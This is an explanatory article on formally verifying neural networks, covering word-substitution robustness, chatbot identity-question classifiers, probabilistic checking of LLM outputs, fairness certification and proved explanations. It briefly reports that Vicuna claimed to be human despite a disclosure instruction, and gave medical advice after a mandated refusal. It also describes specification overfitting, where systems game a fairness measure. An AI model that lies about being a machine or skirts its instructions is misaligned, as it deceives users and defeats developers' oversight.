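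Real networks use many numbers per word, which makes the bound less exact. Suppose the vector for "best" is (0.9, 0.3) and the vector for "finest" is (0.5, 0.7). Jia and colleagues draw the smallest box around all the options, so the first number ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second from 0.3 to 0.7. Like the separate ranges for pixels, the box includes combinations that match neither word, such as (0.9, 0.7). The method then passes these ranges from layer to layer, and they tend to widen.

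Jia and colleagues kept the ranges narrow by training the network to reduce the worst error that the ranges allow, as well as the ordinary errors. They also added a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that the boxes fit more closely. Without this layer, they could prove the correct answer for at most 52.2% of the reviews they used for tuning. If half of these were positive, a network that called every review positive would have done almost as well.

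They tested the networks on 1,000 reviews, using both proofs and a search program that tries combinations of substitutes to cause a mistake. The table gives the results for their best type of network.

| Training | Still correct after the search | Proved correct for every version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With the worst-case bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

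The true share of reviews classified correctly under every substitution lies between the two columns, which differ by at most a percentage point for the last network. The proofs for all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the search took over 3 hours. The gain in robustness came with a fall in accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Still, the ordinary network was fragile. It correctly classified a review that began "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but changed its answer to positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

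The method does not carry over to large language models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges become too wide to be useful for BERT, a widely used language model with many layers. The paper instead uses randomized smoothing and obtains guarantees for 76.45% of IMDB reviews. As with pictures, such guarantees have a small chance of being false.

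### When the synonym changes the answer

All these proofs assume that the word substitutions don't change the text's correct label. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight neighbours per word and used a language model to remove those that made the text much less probable. In earlier work with similar lists of substitutes, people judged altered texts and found that the texts kept their label. But when a review has 10³¹ versions, people can check only a few of them.

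Near-synonyms can also form chains that link words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as the same word, which would have made robustness automatic. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 would have merged into one, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Global robustness fails for pictures in the same way, because a series of small steps connects any two of them. Jia and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing each word of the original text to be replaced only once.

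Even one word substitution can be too many when the task depends on exact meaning. Jia and colleagues also tested networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Casadio and colleagues note that replacing "good" with "best" can change the correct answer in this task. For example, "The café serves good soup" implies that the soup is good, but not that it is the best. If the list for "good" contains "best", the specification requires the network to give the same answer in both cases, so proving that the network meets it proves that the network is wrong about the second.

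Other text specifications have similar exceptions. Casadio and colleagues mention one by Welbl and colleagues from 2020, which requires that a network never become more confident when words are removed from its input. This needs no list of synonyms, and it catches networks that ignore most of their input. But someone who sees only the first three words of the review "I liked it, but the ending was dull" has good reason to be more confident that the review is positive than someone who reads all of it.

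### Regions built from paraphrases

People rarely rephrase a question by swapping one word at a time. Casadio and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when a user asks, as some proposed laws would require. This requirement concerns the task itself and is easy to state in words. But as with the driving rule, the precondition is hard to specify, because users can ask in countless ways, such as "Am i texting to a real human?" or "I'm a man, what about you?".

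They place a small classifier in front of the chatbot to recognise such questions. An existing language model turns each sentence into a vector. The classifier takes 30 numbers per sentence and decides whether the sentence asks about the chatbot's identity. The verifier checks only the classifier, so the proof does not cover the far larger language model that produces the vectors.

To build a region, they start from one question, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", and automatically generate variants by repeating a word, leaving one out, or changing the tense or word order. They convert the original and its variants into vectors, rotate the axes to fit these points as closely as possible, and draw the smallest box around them. The verifier must then prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box as a question about identity.

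One of the variants is "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?". The "not" is harmless here because the honest answer still discloses that the user is talking to a machine. For a second collection, made up of medical questions that a chatbot should decline to answer, the researchers left out negation because "no pain when straightening knee" may no longer be a medical query. A general rule about negation would therefore be wrong for one of the two tasks.

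Casadio and colleagues compared these boxes with plain cubes around each of 3,400 questions about identity. They also generated 144,500 altered versions of the questions to see how many would fall inside. When each number could change by only 0.005, ERAN, a fast verifier, proved the property for 89% of the cubes, but cubes this small contained just 2% of the altered questions. At 0.05, the cubes contained 38% of the altered questions, but ERAN proved the property for none of the cubes.

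The boxes built from changed words have about the same volume as the larger cubes but contain 48% of the altered questions. Marabou, a slower and more exact verifier, verified 12% of these boxes, compared with 2% of the larger cubes. Training the classifier on the worst points in each box raised the share of boxes verified from 12% to 45%. For the medical questions, Marabou verified 82% of the boxes built from rephrased sentences, after similar training.

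Building regions from language instead of fixed distances clearly helps, but the 48% figure needs caution. The altered questions come from the same 3,400 originals, partly through the same rules that shaped the boxes, so they are less new than a new user's question. The figure also counts all boxes, including the majority that Marabou could not verify, so the share of altered questions covered by a proof is presumably lower.

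Training on the boxes also makes the classifier flag more questions as identity questions. On unaltered test questions, the share of identity questions it caught rose from 91% to 99%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 96% to 85%. With vectors from a larger language model, it caught 99.8% of identity questions, but only 60% of its flags were correct. The specification doesn't limit false alarms, so a classifier that flagged every sentence would satisfy it perfectly.

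### Verified regions that contain the wrong sentences

One of the questions about identity is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, to rephrase it and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?". The new sentence is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is a machine, but if its vector lies in a verified box, the classifier provably treats it as one. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error and propose reporting how many such sentences land in verified regions alongside the share of regions proved.

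This can happen because the language model gives similar vectors to sentences with different meanings, or because the rephrasing changes the meaning before anyone draws the box. To estimate how common the second problem is, two people judged 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For simple changes to letters and words in the identity questions, they considered the label wrong in 1% and 5% of cases. For Vicuna's rephrasings of these questions, the figures were 20% and 24%.

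Vicuna produced five rephrasings per sentence. If each one has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all five are right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so about two thirds of the regions would include at least one sentence that doesn't belong. The real share may be lower because mistakes probably cluster on difficult sentences. The sample was also small, at 50 rephrasings per collection, but errors of this size are still hard to ignore in a specification.

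The two judges also disagreed a good deal about which labels were wrong. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers describe as below satisfactory. In one difficult case, the user asks whether computers having feelings would "make you a computer or an actual human", and Vicuna replaced "you" with "it". Both judges found the meaning very similar but said the label no longer applied, because the new question is about computers in general.

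As a remedy, Casadio and colleagues discard rephrasings whose vectors differ too much in direction from the original's. With the smallest language model, 92% of Vicuna's medical rephrasings passed this test, but the judges found the meaning the same or nearly the same in only 74% and 70% of their sample. The test also relies on the vectors whose reliability is in doubt, so if the language model gives similar vectors to sentences with different meanings, rephrasings that change the meaning will tend to pass.

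How much an embedding error matters depends on which requests the verified region is meant to contain. If a classifier blocks dangerous requests, a harmless sentence that falls inside a region meant for them is refused unnecessarily, whereas a dangerous request that falls inside a region meant for safe ones is provably accepted. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend verifying only regions of the class that the system must catch.

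### Checking the text that a model generates

A classifier has one correct answer for each review, but a chatbot can answer the same question well in thousands of ways. Requiring the same answer for similar inputs would be pointless, since a model that picks words at random often gives different answers to the same input. A specification for generated text has to describe a property that all acceptable answers share.

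Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, use the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the possible continuations of a text form a tree with a probability on each branch. The full tree is far too large to build, because the model can choose from thousands of tokens at every step.

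Their tool, LLMChecker, keeps only the most likely branches. It adds tokens in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k, and groups all other tokens into one branch that it doesn't extend. It repeats this for each branch it keeps, up to a fixed length. A scoring function then gives every text in the tree a number. A gender score, for example, is positive if the text leans towards male words and negative if it leans towards female ones.

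The user writes the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a language for statements about chance and time. The query

P(F gender > 0)

asks for the probability that the score is above zero at some point, where F stands for "eventually". With G instead of F, the condition has to hold at every step. An existing program, Storm, computes the answer from the tree.

As an invented example, suppose the most likely tokens after "The player won because" are "he" with probability 0.5, "of" with 0.2 and "the" with 0.15. With α at 0.8, the tool keeps all three, because the first two add up to only 0.7, and sends the remaining 0.15 to the dead end. Suppose also that "his" follows "of" with probability 0.4, and that no token kept after "the" is a male word. The probability of a male word within two tokens is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58.

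Gross and colleagues started from this phrase and looked five tokens ahead. For Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the tool returned 0.0365 for male words and 0.0030 for female ones. They also started from "Lolita, light of my life," to see whether models would reproduce the novel's next words. The probability of a close match after five tokens was 0.33 for Gemma-7B, one of Google's open models, and 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B.

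Another query measured whether Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta, continued "The exam was" with positive or negative text. Gross and colleagues write that the model produced mostly negative text, but they report a higher probability for clearly positive text (0.01) than for clearly negative text (0.003).

### What the tree leaves out

The dead ends matter more than one would expect from these small numbers. In the invented example, suppose the tool also discards 15% after "of" and 15% after "the". The unexamined share is then 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.20, so the true probability of a male word could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.78.

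The lost probability grows with every token. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A result of 0.0365 is therefore a lower bound, and about two thirds of the probability may lie outside the tree. This makes the tool better at showing that a model misbehaves than that it doesn't. A 33% chance of copying a novel is a solid finding, because the missing branches could only raise it. A result of zero would show only that the model doesn't misbehave in the branches examined.

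For a test of readability over ten tokens, Gross and colleagues set α to 0.6 and k to 3. If each step keeps 60% of the probability, 0.6% remains after ten steps. The tool returned 0.0158 for Gemma-2B and 0.0000 for Llama-2-7b, and they conclude that Gemma's text is slightly more readable. But this query requires the text to stay readable at every step, and continuations that reach a dead end apparently count as failures. The researchers found in a separate test that Gemma concentrates more of its probability on a few tokens, and this alone may explain the difference.

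A less severe cut distorts the result less. With only two tokens of lookahead, raising k from 9 to 32,000 changed the result for male words from 0.004 to 0.005. But longer texts quickly become impractical to check. The five-token tree for Mistral-7B had about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check.

Each result also applies to only one starting text. The proofs for film reviews cover every allowed version of the input, but this method cannot prove a bound for a set of synonyms without building a tree for each one. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with other words, "athlete" and "champ" led to male words much more often than "contestant" did. They could measure this difference exactly within the limits of the trees.

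The meaning of a query depends on its scoring function. Counting male and female words is simple and precise, but it cannot distinguish a prejudiced sentence from a report on a men's tennis final. The sentiment score comes from another trained model, so a query about sentiment is actually about that model's output.

### Test suites and requirements in ordinary language

People who build language systems more often write test suites. A behavioural test suite groups its cases by the ability or failing they test, such as handling negation. In a suite for testing hate-speech detectors, one sentence says it is disheartening that people still demand the death of women. The sentence contains the words of a threat but condemns it, so the correct label is "not hateful". A measure of distance between words would hardly separate this sentence from the threat itself.

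Each case needs only an input and an expected result, which a person can supply without defining hate speech. As with any testing, though, the cases cover only some of the possible inputs. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) uses a suite of about 177,000 cases for film reviews and similar texts. A single seven-word sentence has more versions than that if each word can be kept or replaced with one of five substitutes.

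Luz de Araujo and Roth also turned the groups of test cases into written rules, such as "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer". They wrote 144 rules for four tasks and added them to language models' instructions. Models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters did worse on average with the rules than without them, while larger ones did better. ChatGPT, in a version from March 2023, improved on four of five measures. Some improvements extended to abilities whose rules the researchers had deliberately left out.

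Before a verifier could check the rule about typos, someone would have to list the permitted typos for each word. The requirement would then resemble the one for synonyms. The list would also need exceptions, since a typo can turn "now" into "not". The rule as written in English leaves all this to the reader's common sense.

Developers of large models also state intended behaviour in ordinary language, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Prose can describe conduct for which nobody has a formula, such as when a model should refuse a request, and it can rely on judgement in cases its writers did not foresee. But a verifier needs one condition on the input tokens and another on the output tokens, and most sentences in such documents provide neither.

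A formal version of the rule that a chatbot must not give medical advice would need a precondition that picks out every conversation in which someone seeks such advice. One entry in the medical collection that Casadio and colleagues used is just "Hair loss!", which isn't a question. The postcondition would have to exclude every reply that contains advice, including replies in which the chatbot first declines and then gives it anyway. Vicuna did this in several cases when the researchers told it to answer medical queries only with a fixed refusal.

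Vicuna, given a similar instruction about its identity, returned the required sentence for 58% of the questions that called for it and claimed to be human at least five times. Newer models may follow such instructions far more reliably, but a high success rate in tests would not prove that they always do.

A developer can make parts of a written specification formal. For example, the specification can require that a reply never exceed 200 words or never contain a certain password, and ordinary code can enforce both rules. The developer can make the disclosure rule partly formal by having a classifier trigger a fixed reply. Code can guarantee the reply once the classifier triggers it, but someone still has to establish that the classifier recognises every question about identity.

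No set of rules is likely to cover everything. The rules Luz de Araujo and Roth used for judging sentiment cover the names of people and places but not the names of organisations, which should be just as irrelevant. They add in a footnote that "If one could completely specify a task, training a model would be unnecessary." This repeats the circularity objection, which does not count against a partial rule such as one about organisations.

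## Fairness as a specification, from credit forms to faces and text

A bank can require that an applicant's gender make no difference to a loan decision, even though nobody has a formula for who deserves a loan. Such fairness constraints are one of the three kinds of higher-level specification that Alberti and colleagues mention. They avoid part of the problem with images and text because they compare two decisions by the same network without specifying which is correct.

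The simplest version is dependency fairness. It concerns a protected attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, on which a decision must not depend:

for all x and x′ that agree on everything except the protected attribute, f(x) = f(x′)

On a credit form, the protected attribute is a separate entry, so the precondition that two applicants differ only in that attribute is as easy to write as the preconditions for ACAS Xu. It covers every possible applicant and needs no stored examples. Unlike global robustness, it lets the network treat different incomes differently, because changing only an applicant's gender, however many times, never changes their income.

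Dependency fairness is a partial specification, and a network that rejects everyone satisfies it.

### Two copies of one network

A single decision cannot violate dependency fairness, because a violation always involves a pair of applicants. Suppose a bank approves a loan if

0.5 × income + 0.1 × gender ≥ 0.3

where income runs from 0 to 1 and gender is coded as 0 or 1. To check this rule, one gives the same income to two copies of it, sets gender to 0 in the first copy and 1 in the second, and asks for an income at which only one copy approves the loan. An income of 0.5 is a counterexample, since the scores are 0.25 and 0.35. The decisions differ for all incomes from 0.4 up to 0.6.

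In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) turn this idea into a query that existing verifiers can handle. They build one network with three parts. The first part takes an applicant and produces a version of that applicant for each value of the protected attribute. The second contains a copy of the original network for each version. The third combines the copies' outputs into a single number, which is negative exactly when the decisions differ.

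For the bank's rule, let d₁ and d₂ be the two scores minus 0.3. The third part can then compute

max(min(d₁, d₂), min(−d₁, −d₂))

The first minimum is at least 0 if both copies approve, and the second is at least 0 if both reject. At an income of 0.5, d₁ is −0.05 and d₂ is 0.05, so the result is −0.05 and the rule fails. ReLU units can compute maxima and minima exactly, so the verifier receives an ordinary network and checks the ordinary property that its output is never negative.

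The disadvantage is size, since two copies have twice as many units and an attribute with five values needs five copies. Boetius and Leue did not test the construction in experiments.

### Dividing the applicants into pieces

In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) present a specialised method for certifying a property they call causal fairness. Their tool, Libra, implements the method.

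In principle, one could work backwards from each decision to find all the applicants who receive it. Suppose a network denies credit to people over 60 who request more than 10,000 euros and approves everyone else. If we ignore age, the network denies some requests above 10,000 euros and approves some requests of every size. The two ranges overlap above 10,000 euros, so age affects the decision there. But doing this exactly requires considering every combination of units being on or off, and twenty units alone have over a million combinations.

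Libra therefore first runs a forward analysis, which is fast. It divides the input space into pieces until few units in each piece remain undecided. It never divides along the protected attribute, so all versions of an applicant stay in the same piece, and different processors can check the pieces independently. Some pieces need no further work because every applicant in them receives the same decision. The slower backward analysis handles the rest.

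Urban and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with four hidden units and two inputs between 0 and 1, the amount requested and the applicant's age. They allow at most two undecided units per piece and no piece narrower than 0.25. Libra first splits the amounts at 0.5. The lower half has only one undecided unit, and the backward analysis proves it fair. Libra then splits the upper half at 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75, it finds that age affects the decision for amounts above 0.54. The last quarter still has too many undecided units and is already as narrow as allowed, so Libra leaves it out. In total, Libra proves fairness for 54% of the inputs, finds bias in 21%, and gives no answer for 25%.

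### What Libra proved about credit and income

To test Libra on networks whose bias they could control, Urban and colleagues first made their data fair. They kept only the records of the largest ethnic group, say 500 white people, and added copies relabelled as Asian and Hispanic. Records that differed only in ethnicity then always had the same outcome.

They did the same for age in a German credit dataset. They made a biased version by randomly giving bad credit ratings to people aged 60 or over who had requested more than 1,000 euros. They trained eight networks on each version. Every network had 17 inputs and 20 hidden units, and Libra analysed its whole input space. For the larger loans, age affected the decision in about 7% of the inputs for the median network trained on fair data, and in about 24% for the median network trained on biased data. Libra proved the remaining inputs fair,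 about 93% and 76% respectively.

Training on fair data did not make the networks completely fair. The data contained no unequal pairs, but it covered only a small part of the input space, and training did not determine how the networks behaved elsewhere.

Size is the main obstacle. The next table shows how much of the input space Libra could analyse for networks that predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The networks were trained on census data made fair with respect to gender.

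| Hidden units | Inputs analysed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 1.5 hours |
| 80 | 61.4% | 10.4 hours |
| 320 | 24.3% | 9.7 hours |
| 1,280 | no result | stopped after 13 hours |

These percentages are the shares of inputs analysed, and an analysed input may turn out to be biased. For the network with 320 units, however, the forward analysis alone proved all 24.3% fair. Narrower questions are much easier to answer. For single white people aged up to 53 with blue-collar jobs in the private sector, Libra analysed 99.9% of the inputs of the largest network in about seven minutes.

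All these percentages are shares of the possible combinations of answers, not of people. Each combination counts equally, even if no applicant would give it, although Libra can use real frequencies if someone supplies them.

In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) compute the percentage of individuals for whom a network's decision is provably fair. They report that their method is more accurate than earlier tools and several orders of magnitude faster on four common fairness datasets. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) aims to certify fairness through the training process instead of checking a finished network.

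### When a postcode stands in for ethnicity

Suppose another bank uses the score

0.5 × income + 0.3 × postcode

and approves loans from 0.4 upwards. The postcode is 1 for one district and 0 for another. Ethnicity doesn't appear in the score, so two copies that differ only in ethnicity always agree, and the rule satisfies dependency fairness.

Now suppose 90% of group A but only 10% of group B live in the first district. An applicant with an income of 0.6 scores 0.6 there and 0.3 in the other district. At this income, the bank approves 90% of applicants from group A and 10% from group B. The proof is valid, but few people would call the result fair. Boetius and Leue consider dependency fairness overly simplistic because a network that never receives the attribute satisfies it trivially.

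Urban and colleagues suggest treating the postcode as sensitive too. The two copies then receive different postcodes, and the verifier finds the unequal decisions at an income of 0.6. But income may also differ between the groups. If the bank treats income as sensitive as well, no other inputs remain, and only a rule that gives everyone the same decision can pass.

Someone therefore has to decide which differences are allowed to affect the model's output. Urban and colleagues say that a causal model, an account of which attributes influence which others, can guide this choice, though people can disagree about the causal model too.

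Libra's results on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, illustrate how much depends on the choice. Urban and colleagues checked whether the number of previous offences affects the predicted risk for white people. In the median network trained on fair data, it did for about 18% of the relevant inputs. They regard this dependence as intended, since previous offences are a reason to expect new ones. Had they found the same dependence on ethnicity, they would have called it discrimination, although the formula is identical in both cases.

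### Equal treatment and equal rates

Dependency fairness is a version of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Under dependency fairness, two people are similar if they differ only in the protected attribute. Group fairness instead compares whole groups, for example by requiring a bank to approve the same share of men and women.

The postcode rule satisfies dependency fairness but not group fairness, so dependency fairness is not in general the stronger property, although Urban and colleagues describe it that way. A rule can also satisfy group fairness but not dependency fairness. Suppose a bank approves men with above-average incomes and women with below-average incomes, and half of each group qualifies. The approval rates are equal, but every woman receives the opposite decision from a man with the same income.

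Satisfying both can be difficult. Suppose half of group A but only a quarter of group B earns more than 0.6, and the bank approves everyone above that limit. Applicants with the same income get the same decision, but the approval rates are 50% for group A and 25% for group B. A lower limit for group B would equalise the rates but would treat some applicants with the same income differently. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that the two ideas may seem to conflict and that politics, justice and philosophy offer different perspectives on them. For instance, if the income gap results from past discrimination, one can argue that an equal limit perpetuates it. One can also argue that an applicant should not be rejected because of how others in the same group are doing.

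In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) point out weaknesses in both group and individual fairness. A system can satisfy group fairness and still discriminate against individuals or smaller subgroups. Individual fairness lacks a widely accepted measure of who is similar, and it may encode people's existing biases.

The definitions also require different information. An approval rate depends on how common each kind of applicant is, so a verifier needs a description of the population as well as the network. Another definition, equality of opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among qualified applicants. The bank must therefore know who is qualified, which requires a definition of a correct decision that dependency fairness does not need.

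### Faces, where no pixel holds the attribute

A photograph has no entry for skin tone. Making someone's skin lighter changes thousands of pixels by amounts that depend on the light and the shape of the face, and no formula identifies the pixels that belong to skin. The two-copy construction still works, but nobody can write the part that produces the second version of a person.

Peychev and colleagues use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, for this part. Their model, Glow, turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers, called its code, and can turn the code back into exactly the same picture. To find the direction that corresponds to pale skin, they average the codes of faces labelled as pale, average the codes of the others, and subtract. If z is the code of a face and a is this direction, the similar faces have the codes

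z + t × a, for all t from −1 to 1

If each code had only two numbers, and the codes averaged (0.8, 0.3) for pale faces and (0.2, 0.1) for the rest, then a would be the difference, (0.6, 0.2). The faces similar to one with the code (0.4, 0.5) would be those with codes on the straight line from (−0.2, 0.3) to (1.0, 0.7). The corresponding pictures form a complicated curve in pixel space.

The method, called LASSI, trains another network to turn each code into 512 numbers, so that all versions of a face end up close together. A classifier then uses these numbers. Two calculations based on randomized smoothing provide the guarantee. The first finds a distance from a central point within which all versions must lie, and the second finds how far one can move from that point before the classifier's answer might change. If the first distance is smaller than the second, for example 0.3 and 0.5, all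 versions receive the same answer. Like other guarantees based on random samples, this one has a small chance of being false.

The researchers tested LASSI on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and FairFace, which contains similar numbers of people from seven ethnic groups. The share certified is the share of test pictures for which they obtained the guarantee.

| Task | Protected attribute | Certified: ordinary training | Certified: LASSI | Accuracy: ordinary training | Accuracy: LASSI |
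|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | Pale skin | 0.6% | 98.0% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| Smiling or not | Pale skin, youth and blond hair | 0.0% | 86.5% | 86.2% | 85.5% |
| Earrings or not | Pale skin | 24.3% | 98.5% | 81.3% | 85.0% |
| Under or over 30 | Black | 5.7% | 95.0% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| Nine age groups | Black | 0.0% | 65.9% | 42.2% | 41.5% |

The gains are large, and accuracy barely falls. The low shares for ordinary training show only that the guarantee failed, not that those networks discriminate. A classifier that always answered "no earrings" would also be perfectly fair, and it would be right for 78% of the test pictures.

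All these guarantees concern the faces that Glow produces and assume that Glow changes the intended attribute. If the people labelled as pale in the training pictures also tend to wear more makeup, the computed direction also changes makeup. Peychev and colleagues tried another direction, taken from a simple classifier that separates pale faces from the rest, which may reduce such mixing. This direction and a different range for t changed the specification, though the task and the named attribute stayed the same, and ordinary training then led to guarantees for 34.0% of the pictures instead of 0.6%.

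Glow may also fail to produce some faces that a person would consider similar, and the guarantee does not cover those. Peychev and colleagues checked the generated pictures by eye and acknowledge that certificates may not hold in the real world. In their scheme, a "data regulator" defines fairness by choosing Glow, the direction and the range before anyone trains a classifier. The regulator could understand "people who differ only in skin tone", but would have to approve a trained network and a list of 12,288 numbers.

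### Comments, and sentence pairs that people judge

Text often mentions protected groups openly, so a program can produce the second version by replacing words, but it can replace the wrong ones. It could turn "Christian" into "Muslim" throughout a comment, and the specification would then require a filter for toxic comments to treat both versions alike. But a program like this can also turn "white house" into "black house", even though the phrase has nothing to do with ethnicity.

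Some word replacements change the correct classification. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, compare a comment that calls a film "so old" with one that calls it "so gay". Only the second is clearly toxic, so it would be wrong to require a classifier to treat them the same. Similarity also depends on the task. Two biographies that differ only in gender may count as similar for an employer but not for a dating site.

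Dorner and colleagues therefore asked people which pairs deserve equal treatment. They altered real online comments using word lists, a network trained to rewrite mentions of groups, and the language model GPT-3. They showed each of 720 pairs of original and altered comments to nine paid online workers. The majority wanted equal treatment for 97.5% of the pairs from word lists, 96.2% of those from the rewriting network and 93.7% of those from GPT-3. Individual workers agreed less often, in 83% to 86% of their answers.

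Those 720 pairs covered only changes between men and women, Christians and Muslims, and Black and white people. The full collection also included changes from one kind of group to another. In a random sample of 500 pairs from it, a majority of workers wanted equal treatment for only 78.8%. One pair replaced "You boys" with "You Hindus" in a question about going fishing on vacation. Workers often rejected such pairs because the new version can sound mocking.

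The full collection had 100,000 pairs, too many for people to judge, so the researchers trained a classifier on 5,490 judged pairs to predict the rest. At its normal setting, it classified 81.1% of the sample correctly, barely better than always answering "equal treatment", and it identified only 28.6% of the pairs that did not deserve equal treatment. The human labels were unreliable too. The researchers selected 500 doubtful pairs for which one worker and the classifier had both favoured equal treatment, and asked two more people about each. For 47% of these pairs, the majority of the three people opposed equal treatment.

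Finally, they trained toxicity filters with a penalty for scoring the two comments in a pair differently. An ordinary filter gave both comments the same answer in 82.1% of the pairs that people had judged similar. Applying the penalty to all 100,000 pairs raised this share to 96.5%. Leaving out the pairs that the classifier rejected raised it to 97.4%, but the difference between these two results is small enough to be chance. In both cases, balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on toxic and harmless comments, fell from 88.2% to 85.9%.

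None of this proves anything about new comments. Checking a fixed list of pairs doesn't need a verifier, since anyone can run the filter on both sentences. The specification is a set of labelled examples and, like labelled pictures, doesn't define what should happen in cases between them. Dorner and colleagues warn against using their labels directly for important decisions, because the workers disagreed substantially, came mainly from the United States, and were neither experts in discrimination law nor directly affected. They also note that, instead of using a majority vote, one could require equal treatment whenever a single person considers it necessary.

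### A better score and a worse system

Developers who measure fairness usually try to improve the score. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term specification overfitting for systems that improve on a specified measure at the expense of the underlying aim or their main task.

The toxicity filters show both effects. A filter trained on pairs made with a list of 50 words treated both texts equally in 98.3% of new pairs made the same way, but in only 86.3% of pairs made by the rewriting network. Testing it with the word list alone would have overestimated its fairness.

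In another experiment, Dorner and colleagues added 10,000 bad pairs, each combining a toxic comment with an unrelated harmless one. The resulting filter gave both comments the same answer in 97.8% of the pairs that people had judged similar, slightly more than the filters trained without the bad pairs. But its balanced accuracy fell to 71.1% on average, where guessing would give 50%, and varied widely between training runs. Ranking the filters by fairness score alone would therefore have placed it above more accurate ones. Removing suspicious pairs with the learned classifier raised balanced accuracy to 79.3%.

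Roth and colleagues surveyed 74 papers that measure a requirement such as fairness or robustness in addition to performance on the main task. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve the additional measure, and 48 papers examine how this affected other measures. But 59 give no advice on how developers should use the results, and only one makes a concrete recommendation for getting a better system overall.

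This matters for regulation because the European Union's AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, and a system that meets the relevant standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to Roth and colleagues, the Act implicitly assumes that every requirement has a measure that captures it accurately, and that changing a system to satisfy the measure does no harm elsewhere. If a standard tested only dependency fairness, a bank could pass by deleting the ethnicity column while keeping postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity.

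## Explanations of image classifications that come with a proof

Alberti and colleagues also count formally proved explanations among the higher-level specifications that researchers have proposed. Normally, someone writes a condition on the input, and a verifier checks what the network does when the condition holds. To produce an explanation, a program instead starts from one picture and the network's answer, and searches for the condition. It looks for a set of pixels that provably fixes the answer, meaning that the answer stays the same as long as these pixels keep their values, whatever allowed values the other pixels take. A person then judges whether the set is a good reason for the answer, so nobody has to define a seven or a road sign in advance.

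### Sufficient and minimal explanations

Let v be the input, f(v) the network's answer, and E a set of features, such as pixels. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, call E an explanation if fixing its features is sufficient to fix the answer:

for all x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in E, then f(x) = f(v)

This has the usual form of a precondition and a postcondition, so a verifier can check any proposed set with one query. The set of all features always passes, which makes it useless as an explanation. An explanation is minimal if leaving out any single feature breaks the guarantee:

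for every j in E, some x has xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in E other than j, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

Suppose a network takes three bits and returns 1 if at least two of them are 1. For the input (1, 1, 0), the first two bits are sufficient, because the answer is 1 whatever the third bit is. They are also minimal, because fixing only the first bit allows the input (1, 0, 0) and fixing only the second allows (0, 1, 0), and the answer for both is 0.

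For (1, 1, 1), any two bits are sufficient but no single bit is. This gives three minimal explanations, and the definition provides no basis for choosing among them.

Minimal explanations of the same input can also differ in size. Bassan and Katz give a small network with three input features that are each 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the first two features form a minimal explanation, but so does the third alone. They call an explanation with the fewest possible features a minimum explanation.

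### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed and goes through them in some order. For each feature, a verifier checks whether the answer can change if that feature and all those freed earlier may vary. If the verifier proves that the answer cannot change, the feature is left free. Otherwise, it stays fixed and becomes part of the explanation.

For the three-bit network and the input (1, 1, 1), the algorithm first frees the first bit, since the other two still guarantee the answer. Freeing the second bit too would allow (0, 0, 1), which gives 0, so that bit stays fixed. The third bit also stays fixed, because freeing it would allow (0, 1, 0), which gives 0. The result is the second and third bits, though a different order could have led to a different pair.

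Each bit of (1, 1, 1) could be freed on its own, but freeing two together changes the answer. The algorithm therefore cannot check all features separately and free every one that passes.

One pass through the features is enough. When the verifier finds a counterexample for a feature, that counterexample remains possible as more features become free, so the feature stays necessary. An image of a digit with 784 pixels needs 784 calls to the verifier, whereas trying every set of pixels would need about 10²³⁶. Each call can still take a very long time for a large network.

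The counterexamples are useful in themselves because they show what each pixel in the explanation helps to rule out. For every such pixel, the algorithm has a concrete altered picture that the network classifies differently.

### Digits, road signs and a taxiway

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) lets each free pixel differ from its original value by at most ε, so its guarantee is local robustness restricted to the free pixels. If the network is already robust when every pixel can change by up to ε, the explanation is empty and gives no information about the picture. This happened for one handwritten 0 with ε at 1% of the brightness range. As ε grows, the explanation has to include more pixels.

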